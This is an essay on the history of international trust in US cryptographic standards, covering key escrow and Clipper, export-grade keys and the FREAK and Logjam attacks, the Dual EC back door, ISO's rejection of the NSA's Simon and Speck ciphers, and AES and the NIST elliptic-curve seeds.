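At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key and used it with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted under the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block under a "family key" that all such chips shared.

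To listen to an encrypted call, agents first recorded it along with its access field. They decrypted the field with the family key and sent the serial number inside to the two escrow agencies. Each agency returned its share of the unit key. The agents combined the shares and used the unit key to decrypt the session key, which decrypted the call.

To stop people from leaving the access field out, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test the field only by its 16-bit checksum. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realised in 1994 that because such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a user could try invented fields until the chip accepted one, which took about that many attempts. The call would then go through with strong encryption, and agents who opened the field would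 find nothing useful. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective.

Blaze's discovery hurt wiretappers but not callers, so it gave foreign buyers no new reason to distrust Clipper. They already had enough reason, because the cipher was secret and both escrow agencies belonged to the US government. Price may have mattered as much. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, and that product cost over $1,000 at a time when software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper for this reason even if people had trusted it.

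### The campaign for escrow abroad

Key escrow in one country would achieve little if other countries sold encryption without it. In November 1996 the State Department instructed David Aaron, the American ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to promote "a global key recovery architecture" (*Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies*, 1996). It also reminded him that keeping American firms strong in overseas encryption markets was in the national interest. The OECD, whose 29 members included most rich countries, was then drafting guidelines on cryptography.

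By then the US government no longer expected foreigners to leave their keys with American agencies. In the *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*, American officials told British officials that users could deposit keys with private companies in the United States or abroad, and that the US could recognise foreign key holders if both governments found them acceptable. If another country needed evidence and the keys were in America, the US expected to hand over the decrypted text. The officials hoped the OECD guidelines would win over countries such as Japan.

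In January 1997, Aaron told a security conference in San Francisco that America's allies supported lawful access by governments (*U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation*, 1997). France and Britain did side with the United States at the OECD, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed escrow on civil liberties grounds. A press report circulated by Young (1997) in March described Germany as deeply divided and Japan as resistant at first but moving closer.

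Domestic policy is a better guide to these positions than how well each country got on with Washington. Australia and Canada were among America's closest intelligence partners but opposed the plan. France supported it, despite having expelled five CIA officers in 1995 for spying on a French telecommunications company. At home, France already required official authorisation for most uses of encryption, and it had no objection in principle to governments reading encrypted messages.

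The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, which members adopted on 27 March 1997, stated that national policies "may allow lawful access" to decrypted text or keys, but this was not meant to imply that governments "should, or should not" legislate for it. Other principles favoured market-led development and users' freedom to choose their encryption, but the guidelines also mentioned key management systems as a possible basis for balancing the interests of users and police.

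The OECD's members withheld their endorsement of key escrow but did not reject it. This was still a defeat for Washington, which had wanted the guidelines to win over doubtful countries. *International Cryptography Policy*, from the American privacy group EPIC, and Statewatch's *OECD rejects US-UK-France plan* both overstated the result by describing the guidelines as a rejection.

The European Commission was more critical in October 1997. The European Commission's *Towards A European Framework for Digital Signatures And Encryption* lists several practical objections to escrow:

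- Every extra copy of a key gives insiders and thieves another way in.
- Nobody had run such a system for millions of users, or worked out who would pay for it.
- Criminals could encrypt a message with a key of their own first and then send it through the official system, and police would notice only when they tried to read it.

The Commission also feared that people who expected surveillance would stay offline and "electronic commerce will just not happen". Differing national licensing schemes could obstruct trade within the EU and make European industry less competitive. The paper did not propose banning escrow, and the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, told parliament that it was a consultation document with "no prescription for decryption powers" (Hansard 1997).

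None of these objections depends on the key holder being American. The Commission did expect countries to insist that only national organisations hold their citizens' keys, which implies some distrust of foreign governments in general. Denmark's expert committee on encryption also gave practical reasons against a ban. It concluded in April 1997 that a ban could not be enforced and that criminals would find other ways to communicate, although it planned to look at voluntary escrow.

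### Lotus Notes in Sweden

One American product gave the US government partial access to foreigners' messages. Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, sold the email and office program Notes with 64-bit keys in the United States and wanted to give customers abroad the same protection. In January 1996 it agreed to give the government 24 of the 64 bits in the export version. Each encrypted message carried those bits in a form that only the NSA could read.

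The NSA had to search only 2⁴⁰ keys to read an intercepted message, the same number as for any ordinary export product, while anyone else had to search 2⁶⁴. Foreign customers were therefore no more exposed to the NSA than before, and much better protected against everyone else. The reduction from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁴⁰ was the same as in GEA-1. The 64-bit ceiling came from software that Lotus had licensed from another company, not from a government limit, according to *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996).

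Lotus was open about the arrangement. The Wall Street Journal covered it on 18 January 1996, and a summary, IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), quotes the Notes developer Ray Ozzie as saying, "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution". Yet Swedish public bodies were surprised when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked them about it 22 months later. A translation that Metzger (1997) circulated as *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden* gives a figure of 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish Notes users, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and staff at the defence department, whose head of data security had not known about the keys. Parliament's director said that Sweden should not leave the keys to sensitive information "to the U.S. government or anyone else".

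About 60 Swedish companies answered a survey by an employers' organisation, and they were just as firmly opposed to depositing keys in the United States. They feared that business secrets would leak, or that a foreign court would order their release. The security chief of the bearing maker SKF did not object to lawful access but complained that the Americans acted "as if there are no crooks working within their authorities".

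This is the clearest evidence in the episode of distrust of the United States. Some of the distrust concerned whether American officials could keep secrets, and some concerned their intentions, since the newspaper also mentioned the CIA officers expelled from France. Inspecting the software for hidden flaws could not have settled either worry, because Lotus had already disclosed the means of access. The doubt was about what American officials would do with it, and no Swedish company could audit the NSA to find out.

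The case offers less evidence about whether distrust changes adoption. Swedish organisations had bought Notes without knowing about the 24 bits, so their purchases were not a sign of trust. The newspaper reported complaints but no cancelled contracts.

### Export limits without escrow

Most of these governments were willing to restrict encryption in other ways. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, agreed to set the threshold for controls at 56 bits in general and 64 bits for mass-market products. The 64-bit threshold would expire after two years unless all members agreed to renew it. The United States also wanted special treatment for products with key recovery, but the other members refused. *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (Kuner 1998) translates a press release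 in which the German economics ministry stressed that exporters would still not have to deposit keys with governments. A German export official confirmed the refusal in IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*.

Each side described the agreement as a success. The USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) quotes Aaron saying that it went a long way towards "leveling the playing field for exporters". The German ministry called it a relaxation. Critics saw new restrictions on mass-market software. In its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards, deplored the change. The Australian campaign group EFA complained in *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998* that 33 nations had "bowed to US demands".

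An export limit requires very little trust in the country proposing it. Each government applies the limit to its own companies, can still use encryption as strong as it likes in its own offices, and gives no foreign official a key. Wassenaar members were also revising export controls they already had on encryption. Their agreement shows that they were not rejecting proposals simply because they were American, but because the Wassenaar limits involved no escrow, we can't tell from it whether they disliked escrow in general or only American escrow.

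France's policy suggests that distrust of Washington was not the main obstacle to escrow. Governments that distrusted Washington could have kept escrow and held the keys themselves, as the American plan by then allowed. France had such a system and gave it up, according to GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by civil liberties groups. The survey also found that many countries had recently adopted policies expressly rejecting escrow requirements. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in 1997 was less willing than its predecessor to back the American position.

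Commercial interest also favoured refusal. An American software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee reported that companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had benefited from the American export rules. Their governments had no commercial reason to help Washington remove that advantage. But commercial interest predicts countries' positions at the OECD poorly. A *Prepared Statement* to Congress named suppliers of strong encryption in Britain, Germany and Japan, yet Britain backed the United States, Germany was divided and Japan was moving closer to the American position.

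The US government probably abandoned key escrow mainly because American companies warned that they would lose customers abroad. Jarvis and Martin reached this conclusion after interviewing 11 people involved in the dispute, including former officials. This is weaker evidence about whether those customers would really have left. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, said that "nobody looked too closely" at the companies' claim, and suggested that a product sold in Turkey could have had its keys held in Turkey. Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital rights group, recalled that the argument that foreigners would not trust American products was almost impossible to counter, "whether that argument was true or not".

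Opposition to escrow run by any government, reinforced by commercial interest, therefore seems to explain most of the governments' refusal. Distrust of the United States was stronger among companies and public bodies whose own secrets were at stake. That distrust would probably have defeated any plan that kept all the keys in America, but the US government had stopped insisting on that before the OECD adopted its guidelines.

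### Export-grade keys in 2015

Traces of the export rules remained in web software long after the United States relaxed them. Browsers and websites set up encrypted connections through a protocol called SSL, later TLS, which included deliberately weak "export" options to comply with American law. Many servers still accepted these options in 2015, when researchers published two attacks that exploited them.

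In the first, FREAK, an attacker sits between a browser and a website and changes the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for the export version. A server that still supports the export version replies with a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys discussed so far because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key.) Some browsers, including Apple's Safari and those on Android phones, had a bug that made them accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key, read the traffic and insert material into it. The protocol's designers drafted the relevant version while the export rules were being challenged in court. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted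 the rules by then.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that more than a third of servers accepted export-grade RSA keys. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who gave a range of 5.2 to 36.7 per cent of 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trusted. Most of the affected sites appeared to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which serve pages for many other companies, so a few firms' settings accounted for much of the total.

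Logjam, an attack published two months later, forced connections down to export-grade keys in Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so a browser could be vulnerable without a bug like the one behind FREAK. Its discoverers found that about 8 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

Operators seem to have kept the export options for 15 years mainly because nobody had given them a reason to check. Even the NSA's website was vulnerable to FREAK, and content delivery networks began switching the options off soon after the researchers reported the attack. Removing them was inexpensive, unlike removing a national telephone network. Hardly any operators can have kept them out of trust in the American government, because the options survived the Snowden disclosures of 2013, which badly damaged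 the NSA's reputation.

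## The NSA ciphers that ISO turned down

In April 2018 an ISO committee abandoned Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the NSA had designed and the United States had promoted there for three and a half years. In 2005 the same committee had accepted Dual EC, an American random number generator that cryptographers now believe contained an NSA back door. The Snowden disclosures of 2013 came between the two decisions. They damaged the NSA's reputation but didn't change the size of the American market, and hardly any products used Simon or Speck yet. Neither market pull nor lock-in can therefore easily explain why the committee became less willing to accept the agency's work.

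### How the Dual EC back door works

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. A computer gathers a little true randomness and uses a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. The generator's internal state must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can calculate every later number.

Dual EC's state is a number, *s*. The standard also specifies two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding *P* to itself *s* times gives the point *sP*. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *sP* to *s*. At each step the generator calculates

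next state = *x*(*sP*)
output = *x*(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

where *x* means the first coordinate of the point. Someone who sees the output should be unable to learn the state.

However, there is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, and whoever chose the points may know it. Suppose *d* is 5. An attacker who knows this and sees one output can recover the point *sQ* by trying up to 65,536 values for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying *sQ* by 5 gives 5*sQ*, which equals *sP*, and the first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. The attacker can then predict all the numbers that follow, including those used as secret keys. The real *d* is far too large for an outsider to guess.

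In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe a test of the attack that they ran with colleagues. They did not know the real *d*, so they replaced the points in several software libraries with points whose *d* they knew. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they could then recover the generator's state from an encrypted web connection in under three seconds for one library and in about an hour for another. The test confirmed that anyone with *d* could use the back door, but nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept *d*.

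### How Dual EC became an international standard

By 2003 ISO's committee on IT security, SC 27, had a draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted on it approved. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with *P* and *Q* already filled in. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006.

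Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that named the NSA as the designer, though some insiders knew. In 2004 the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that year, where *Q* had come from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key pair. He said the NSA had "kyboshed" another way of choosing the points, which would have made a back door much harder to build, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered. NIST let users generate their own points but certified only products that used the NSA's.

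In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the points could hide a back door. NIST kept Dual EC in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator.

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In classified memos, NSA staff appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and they called the effort to get the standard through ISO "a challenge in finesse". In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Dozens of other software libraries offered it.

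Cryptographers already suspected Dual EC, but they had not known that it belonged to an organised programme, with its own budget, to weaken commercial encryption. Learning this gave them reason to doubt anything else the NSA proposed. NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft guidance in April 2014, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported, and ISO also withdrew it.

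Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He also said others were free to use whatever points they liked. NIST's certification rule and the payment to RSA are hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013, three months before the newspaper reports. Both are block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. The NSA designed them for devices with very little computing power, such as sensors and door locks. The American national body proposed them to SC 27 in October 2014. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, the aim was to help the Defense Department buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

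Under World Trade Organization rules, an ISO standard would also make it harder for a country to justify blocking products that used an American cipher it disliked. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, give this as a reason the NSA went to ISO, and add that NIST had encouraged the agency to take the ciphers to outside bodies.

Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx are also the main source for what happened next. Both sat on the committee and opposed the ciphers, and Ashur said afterwards that he had worked hard to stop them. They openly criticize the NSA's conduct in their account. A separate report on the early meetings by a member of the British delegation, Newcastle University's *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), supports much of what they say.

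In SC 27, experts meet every six months and decide when a draft is ready, and national bodies then vote on it between meetings. When consensus is in doubt, the committee may treat a two-thirds majority of the votes cast as enough. Many national bodies have no cryptographers to consult and abstain or approve by default, which helps the proposer.

Four countries replied to the first request for comments before a meeting in April 2015. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Norway and Germany opposed them. At the October meeting in Jaipur, delegates disagreed so much that they held a rare poll by country. Three countries were in favour, two were against and the rest abstained. The proposal went forward, although delegates later complained that the rules required a poll of the experts in the room instead.

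When the experts voted in Tampa in April 2016, 8 wanted to send the draft to the national bodies, 16 wanted to keep working on it, and 8 abstained. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the editors of the ISO draft, so they were in charge of answering objections. They answered doubts about security by writing that the committee had already decided to include the ciphers. In October they removed the versions with the smallest blocks, and the experts agreed to a ballot.

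### The three ballots and the vote in Wuhan

The national bodies voted three times, on successive drafts. The shares below leave out abstentions.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed for 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | 16 |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | 15 |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | 15 |

In its information paper, the NSA gives the threshold as an "effective 75%". None of the ballots reached it, though in each one a single country switching sides would have been enough. The NSA is right that a clear majority of those who took a side voted for the ciphers every time. But another 26 national bodies abstained in the first ballot, so only 31 per cent of all those taking part supported the ciphers.

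The second draft passed the two-thirds threshold but did not advance. At the Berlin meeting in October 2017, the editors refused to answer several of the experts' questions. The committee concluded that the draft still faced sustained opposition and asked for a third one. A minority that kept objecting could therefore delay the ciphers even after losing the vote.

The editors joined the April 2018 meeting in Wuhan by Skype and requested a fourth draft. Some experts proposed cancelling the project. Of the 16 countries present, 8 voted to cancel, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained. SC 27 later ratified the cancellation.

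Only 4 countries voted to continue, although 14 had approved the draft about two months earlier. Countries that approve by default are probably less likely to send experts to the meeting in China, so those who attended knew the dispute better than the average voter in the earlier ballot. Some may have liked the ciphers but wanted to end a quarrel that was affecting other projects. The official justification, which was explicitly not a judgement on the ciphers' quality, was that the designers had not explained them properly and that experts did not understand their security well enough.

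### The missing design rationale

A block cipher repeats a simple operation, called a round, many times. Researchers usually attack a shortened version to see how many rounds they can break, and the share of rounds left over is the security margin. Designers are expected to explain how they chose the number of rounds and which attacks they tried. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* points out that a cipher without such an explanation could not have entered the public competition that produced AES.

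The NSA gave no such explanation in 2013. Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2015) included what they called a summary of the design rationale in *SIMON and SPECK*, but experts on the committee kept asking for a rationale. In Jaipur, an NSA designer argued that providing one was not the designers' job and that outside analysis of the ciphers had reached a plateau. Within six months, other researchers had published better attacks on Speck.

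The designers released a fuller paper in June 2017. *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017) put the average security margin at around 30 per cent, and at over 25 per cent for every version. Ashur, Luykx and other experts tried to reproduce these figures from statements elsewhere in the paper and got much lower ones.

The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and 128-bit keys has 68 rounds. The usual attacks follow a statistical pattern through the cipher, and the designers wrote that a single pattern was useful for up to 37 rounds. Attackers can get through more rounds by combining many patterns, which the designers estimated "very conservatively" might add 50 per cent. An attacker can usually gain another round at each end. After the experts objected, the designers changed the 50 per cent to 25 and explained that they had meant the original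 figure as an upper bound.

| | With 50% added | With 25% added |
|---|---|---|
| Single pattern | 37 rounds | 37 rounds |
| Combined patterns | 55.5 | 46.25 |
| One more round at each end | 57.5 | 48.25 |
| Left over, out of 68 | 10.5 | 19.75 |
| Security margin | 15% | 29% |

For this version, the choice between 50 and 25 per cent explains almost all of the disagreement, and the designers showed no calculations for either number. Using the original figure, the experts put most versions of Simon between 12.5 and 27.8 per cent. They found no version of Speck above 18.2 per cent. These were estimates of what an attacker might achieve, and nobody had carried out such attacks. *Differential Cryptanalysis of Round-Reduced Simon and Speck*, an early outside analysis by Abed, List and colleagues, broke slightly more than half the rounds and called the result "only of academic interest".

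The experts in Berlin also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. After the project ended, the NSA said in its information paper that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. This statement covers attacks on the full ciphers but not better attacks on shortened versions, which the experts needed to know about to judge the security margin.

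An earlier denial might not have changed many minds, because anyone who suspected the NSA of planting a weakness would also have expected it to lie. Publishing the calculations behind the number of rounds would have been more useful, since experts could have repeated them without trusting the agency.

### Distrust and technical objections

Some of the objections would have applied to anyone's ciphers. ISO normally expects a cipher to have been public for four or five years before considering it, but these were sixteen months old when the Americans proposed them. The versions with 48-bit blocks had a well-understood weakness. A user should change the key after about 2²⁴ blocks, which is only 100 megabytes of data. ISO had also already standardised two ciphers for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA. Even Curtis Dukes, who had run the NSA's defensive division, doubted whether the world needed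 more.

But delegates also said outright that they distrusted the NSA. Reuters interviewed a dozen current and former delegates and saw their emails for a story that iTnews ran as *NSA backs down in encryption row*. "I don't trust the designers," said Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, citing the Snowden documents. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned". He asked how anyone could expect companies and citizens to use algorithms from a source that had so recently compromised ISO's standards.

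Distrust did not always lead to opposition. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, even though he thought trust in the US government's participants was "now non-existent".

The NSA responded to technical objections by dropping the 48-bit blocks, then every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits, and by publishing a design paper. Yet 8 countries voted against the first draft, 7 against the second and 8 against the third. If small blocks had been the main problem, opposition should have fallen. The opponents still had a technical complaint, the unexplained number of rounds, but their suspicion of the designers gave them more reason to press it.

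In 2005 the committee accepted the NSA's *P* and *Q* for Dual EC with no explanation of where they came from, but by 2018 it would not accept an unexplained number of rounds from the same agency. This is the best evidence in the case that distrust mattered. However, many delegates in 2005 may not have known that the NSA had designed Dual EC, and the committee may have become stricter with everybody after its mistake in accepting it.

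Delegates also worried that the NSA knew a way to break the ciphers that academics had not yet discovered. This was more plausible than a back door like the one in Dual EC, because Simon consists of very simple operations, with no obvious place to hide a secret like *d*. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers had back doors, although he had warned against Dual EC in 2007.

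Anyone could inspect Simon and Speck in full, unlike the secret cipher in China's WAPI, but inspection cannot rule out an undiscovered attack. When some experts demanded proof that there was no back door, an NSA delegate correctly answered that no block cipher in ISO's standards had such a proof. People accept most ciphers because years of attacks have failed and they have some confidence in the designers. The NSA's skill at breaking codes made its ciphers harder to accept on that basis, because the agency was more likely to know of an attack that others had not found.

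The NSA's representatives argued that the committee should judge the ciphers on technical merit, not origin. The agency cited more than 70 outside analyses in the ciphers' favour. Neal Ziring, one of its technical directors, told Tech Monitor that they were "good block ciphers with solid security". NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs* described this look into the agency's design work as "almost unprecedented". The agency had been very open by its own standards, but it had still disclosed less than academic designers routinely do.

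### American allies and Russia

Countries did not take sides on the ciphers according to their alliances. Among America's friends, Germany and Norway objected from the start, Japan and Israel joined them, and Ashur, who represented Belgium, campaigned against the ciphers. In the first round of comments, in early 2015, Russia was the only country besides the United States to support them.

Russia may have been protecting its own interests. By March 2017, ISO was also considering Kuznyechik, a cipher linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. That month, Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin listed it alongside Simon and Speck in *A Statement on Standardization* (2017) and proposed a declaration against the involvement of intelligence agencies "with a history of subversion" in standards organisations. If the committee rejected ciphers because a spy agency had written them, it could have rejected Kuznyechik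 too. There is no direct evidence that this was Russia's motive, and the ballot totals don't show how Russia voted later.

Ashur had to explain why he and his colleagues objected to American ciphers but seemed content with Russian and Chinese ones. He said the NSA's representatives had refused to justify their design choices and had called individual experts incompetent, whereas the Russians and Chinese were "much more cooperative in addressing concerns". Ashur was hardly neutral, but ISO added the Chinese cipher SM4 to its main list of block ciphers in 2021, which fits his explanation. The delegates seem to have distrusted the NSA because of what it had done, rather than distrusting the United States in general.

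### The same ciphers in radio tags

By November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, ISO had published standards for using both Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in a warehouse or open an office door. In its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, NSA welcomed the standards as important for tracking supplies and military equipment. The standards came from a different committee, SC 31, which deals with barcodes and other automatic identification. ISO standards usually take at least three or four years, so SC 31 had probably begun this work well before Wuhan rather than in response to SC 27's decision.

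SC 31 also accepted versions the cryptographers had rejected. The final draft of the second edition of the Speck standard (ISO, 2025) still allowed 64-bit and 96-bit blocks, which the NSA had withdrawn from SC 27 under pressure.

One likely reason is that different people made the decision. In Germany, for example, a national committee on automatic identification handles the Speck standard for tags, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC 29167-22*, so the German cryptographers who opposed the ciphers in SC 27 may have had no say. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Centres of expertise* lists the American standards body ANSI as SC 31's secretariat. That may have helped the proposal, although SC 31's chairman is from Belgium, the country Ashur represented in SC 27.

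SC 31's decision was also smaller. It publishes several security options for tags, including one based on AES and another on PRESENT, and manufacturers can choose among them, so adding Simon and Speck did not amount to a general recommendation. The Speck standard advises users to carry out a "thorough security and risk assessment" and leaves them to pick a suitable version. SC 27's list, by contrast, covers lightweight encryption for any purpose, so a mistake there could spread to many kinds of product.

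Most users of tags had less at stake, but a forged tag could let an intruder into a building. The two committees differed in both their members and the stakes, so we cannot tell which difference mattered more. Despite the NSA's reputation, ISO standardised the agency's ciphers through a committee that was not made up of cryptographers. In March 2026, ISO published the second edition of the Speck standard, which still includes the smaller blocks (ISO, 2026), and a new edition of the Simon standard.

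## American cipher standards that other countries kept using

The cryptographers who rejected Simon and Speck in 2018 were using other American standards to secure their internet connections. These included AES, a cipher that NIST chose in 2000, and a set of elliptic curves published the same year, for which the NSA supplied some numbers without explaining where they came from. NIST has since added standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which several other governments also recommend. All three depend on an American agency's choices, and the first two were already in wide use when the Snowden disclosures appeared.

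### The competition that produced AES

AES replaced DES, an American cipher from the 1970s known for the secrecy around its design. The NSA had influenced that design, and the designers at IBM would not explain certain tables of constants in the cipher. Outsiders learned only in the 1990s that the tables protected DES against a method of attack that IBM and the NSA had kept secret.

In January 1997 NIST announced an open competition for the successor. Entrants from any country had to publish their whole design, analyse how well it resisted known attacks, and give up royalties if they won. Fifteen ciphers from about a dozen countries qualified in August 1998, and the entrants began trying to break one another's ciphers. Cryptographers from rival teams found a flaw in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference where the company presented it. Researchers published weaknesses in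 several others over the following year.

NIST narrowed the candidates to five in August 1999 and invited more attacks on them. It polled the audience on the finalists at a conference in New York the next April. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, did best, with 86 people in favour and 10 against. NIST chose it that October over three American finalists.

Under the adoption rule given earlier, this procedure lowered *p*, the chance of a planted weakness, because the NSA had not written the cipher. It also raised *d*, the chance of finding one, because 14 other teams had a motive to look. Adopters still had to trust NIST a little. If the NSA had secretly known how to break one finalist, it could have steered NIST, which it advised, towards that one. But in 2003 the US government approved AES for its own top-secret documents, which would have been reckless if its codebreakers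 knew of a flaw that others might find.

In 2003, NESSIE, a European research project, and CRYPTREC, a Japanese government review, each recommended AES after studying it independently of NIST. Both also recommended Camellia, a Japanese cipher, so neither recommended AES for lack of an alternative. Network effects then drove adoption. Intel began building AES instructions into its processors in 2010, which made AES faster than its rivals, and Camellia found few users outside Japan.

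AES is now the most widely used cipher of its type, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes a new attack on a shortened version. The attack works against seven of the ten rounds in AES-128 and needs an impractical amount of data, as The Hacker News (2026) explained. The remaining three rounds give a security margin of 30 per cent, about what the NSA claimed for Simon and Speck. The size of the margin therefore cannot explain why cryptographers trusted AES but not Simon and Speck. They could trace the AES margin to decades of published attempts to break the cipher by people with no stake in the result.

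### The unexplained seeds

NIST's elliptic curves had a less open origin. The best known, P-256, has the equation

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*

where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number and everyone who uses the curve shares the same *b*. For each curve the NSA supplied a 160-bit number called a seed. Anyone can put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse, and check that *b* follows from the result. But the agency gave no reason for choosing those seeds, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

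The hash stopped the NSA from picking a weak *b* and working back to a seed, but the agency could still try one seed after another. If one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, roughly a billion attempts would find one, and its seed would look as random as any other. *Dual EC* made this worry more credible, since its back door also depended on constants that the NSA had supplied. Bernstein and Lange (2016) told NIST in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* that after 2013 people began asking whether the NSA had tampered with the curves as well.

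*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) imagines a standard-setter called Jerry, who must produce a curve and supporting data that the public will accept, and estimates how hard it would be for him to sabotage the curve under different tests. A German-led group called Brainpool had already tried to make such manipulation harder. In 2005 it derived its seeds from the digits of π and *e*, and it later complained that nobody had justified NIST's. Germany put Brainpool curves in its passports and identity cards. This happened years before the Snowden leaks, so Germany wanted an explanation even without a scandal. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also published its own curve, but it explained even less about the curve's origin than the NSA had.

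Most practitioners were not alarmed. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that if a weakness were common enough for the NSA to find by trying seeds, public researchers would probably have found it too in more than 15 years of work. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, found this convincing but thought the speculation had still damaged confidence in sound systems.

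### How far Curve25519 replaced the NIST curves

Curve25519, which Daniel Bernstein had published in 2006, benefited most from the doubts. He set criteria for speed and security and chose the smallest number that met them, so he had very little freedom to hide anything. OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to remote servers, made it the default in 2014, and popular messaging apps adopted it too.

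The change was slower on the web. In 2018, Kotzias and colleagues reported on several years of connections from universities and research networks. P-256 accounted for more than four-fifths of the connections that used elliptic curves, though Curve25519 had risen to about a fifth by the start of 2018. Some of this growth would have happened without Snowden, because Curve25519 was faster and programmers were less likely to make dangerous mistakes with it.

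Users moved away from the NIST curves where they could switch one connection at a time, but kept them for website certificates, where everyone had to switch together, even though the same suspicion applied. When a browser connects to a site, the two agree on a curve for that connection alone. Switching is easy because a company can add Curve25519 and fall back on P-256 whenever the other side doesn't support it. A certificate, however, has to work in every visitor's browser, and the industry's rules for certificates long allowed the NIST curves but no signatures based on Curve25519. Valsorda noted in 2023, when he offered a reward for the origin of the curves' seeds, that P-256 and P-384 were still behind the certificates that secure much of the web.

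Blockchain developers, who can choose their cryptography more freely than most, were divided. The blockchain company Chia, in *trusting the curve* (2026), still cited Dual EC as a reason to worry about P-256 and pointed readers to the case for other curves. Ethereum's developers had a proposal to support P-256, largely because the security chips in phones already used it. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* mentioned that proposal while asking the Ethereum community for donations to Valsorda's reward, so some of the same people were preparing to use the curve while paying to find out whether they should worry about it.

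### Where the seeds came from

The most popular theory was that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the curves, had made their seeds by hashing a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had forgotten the exact wording and died in 2023, and people spent years trying to guess it.

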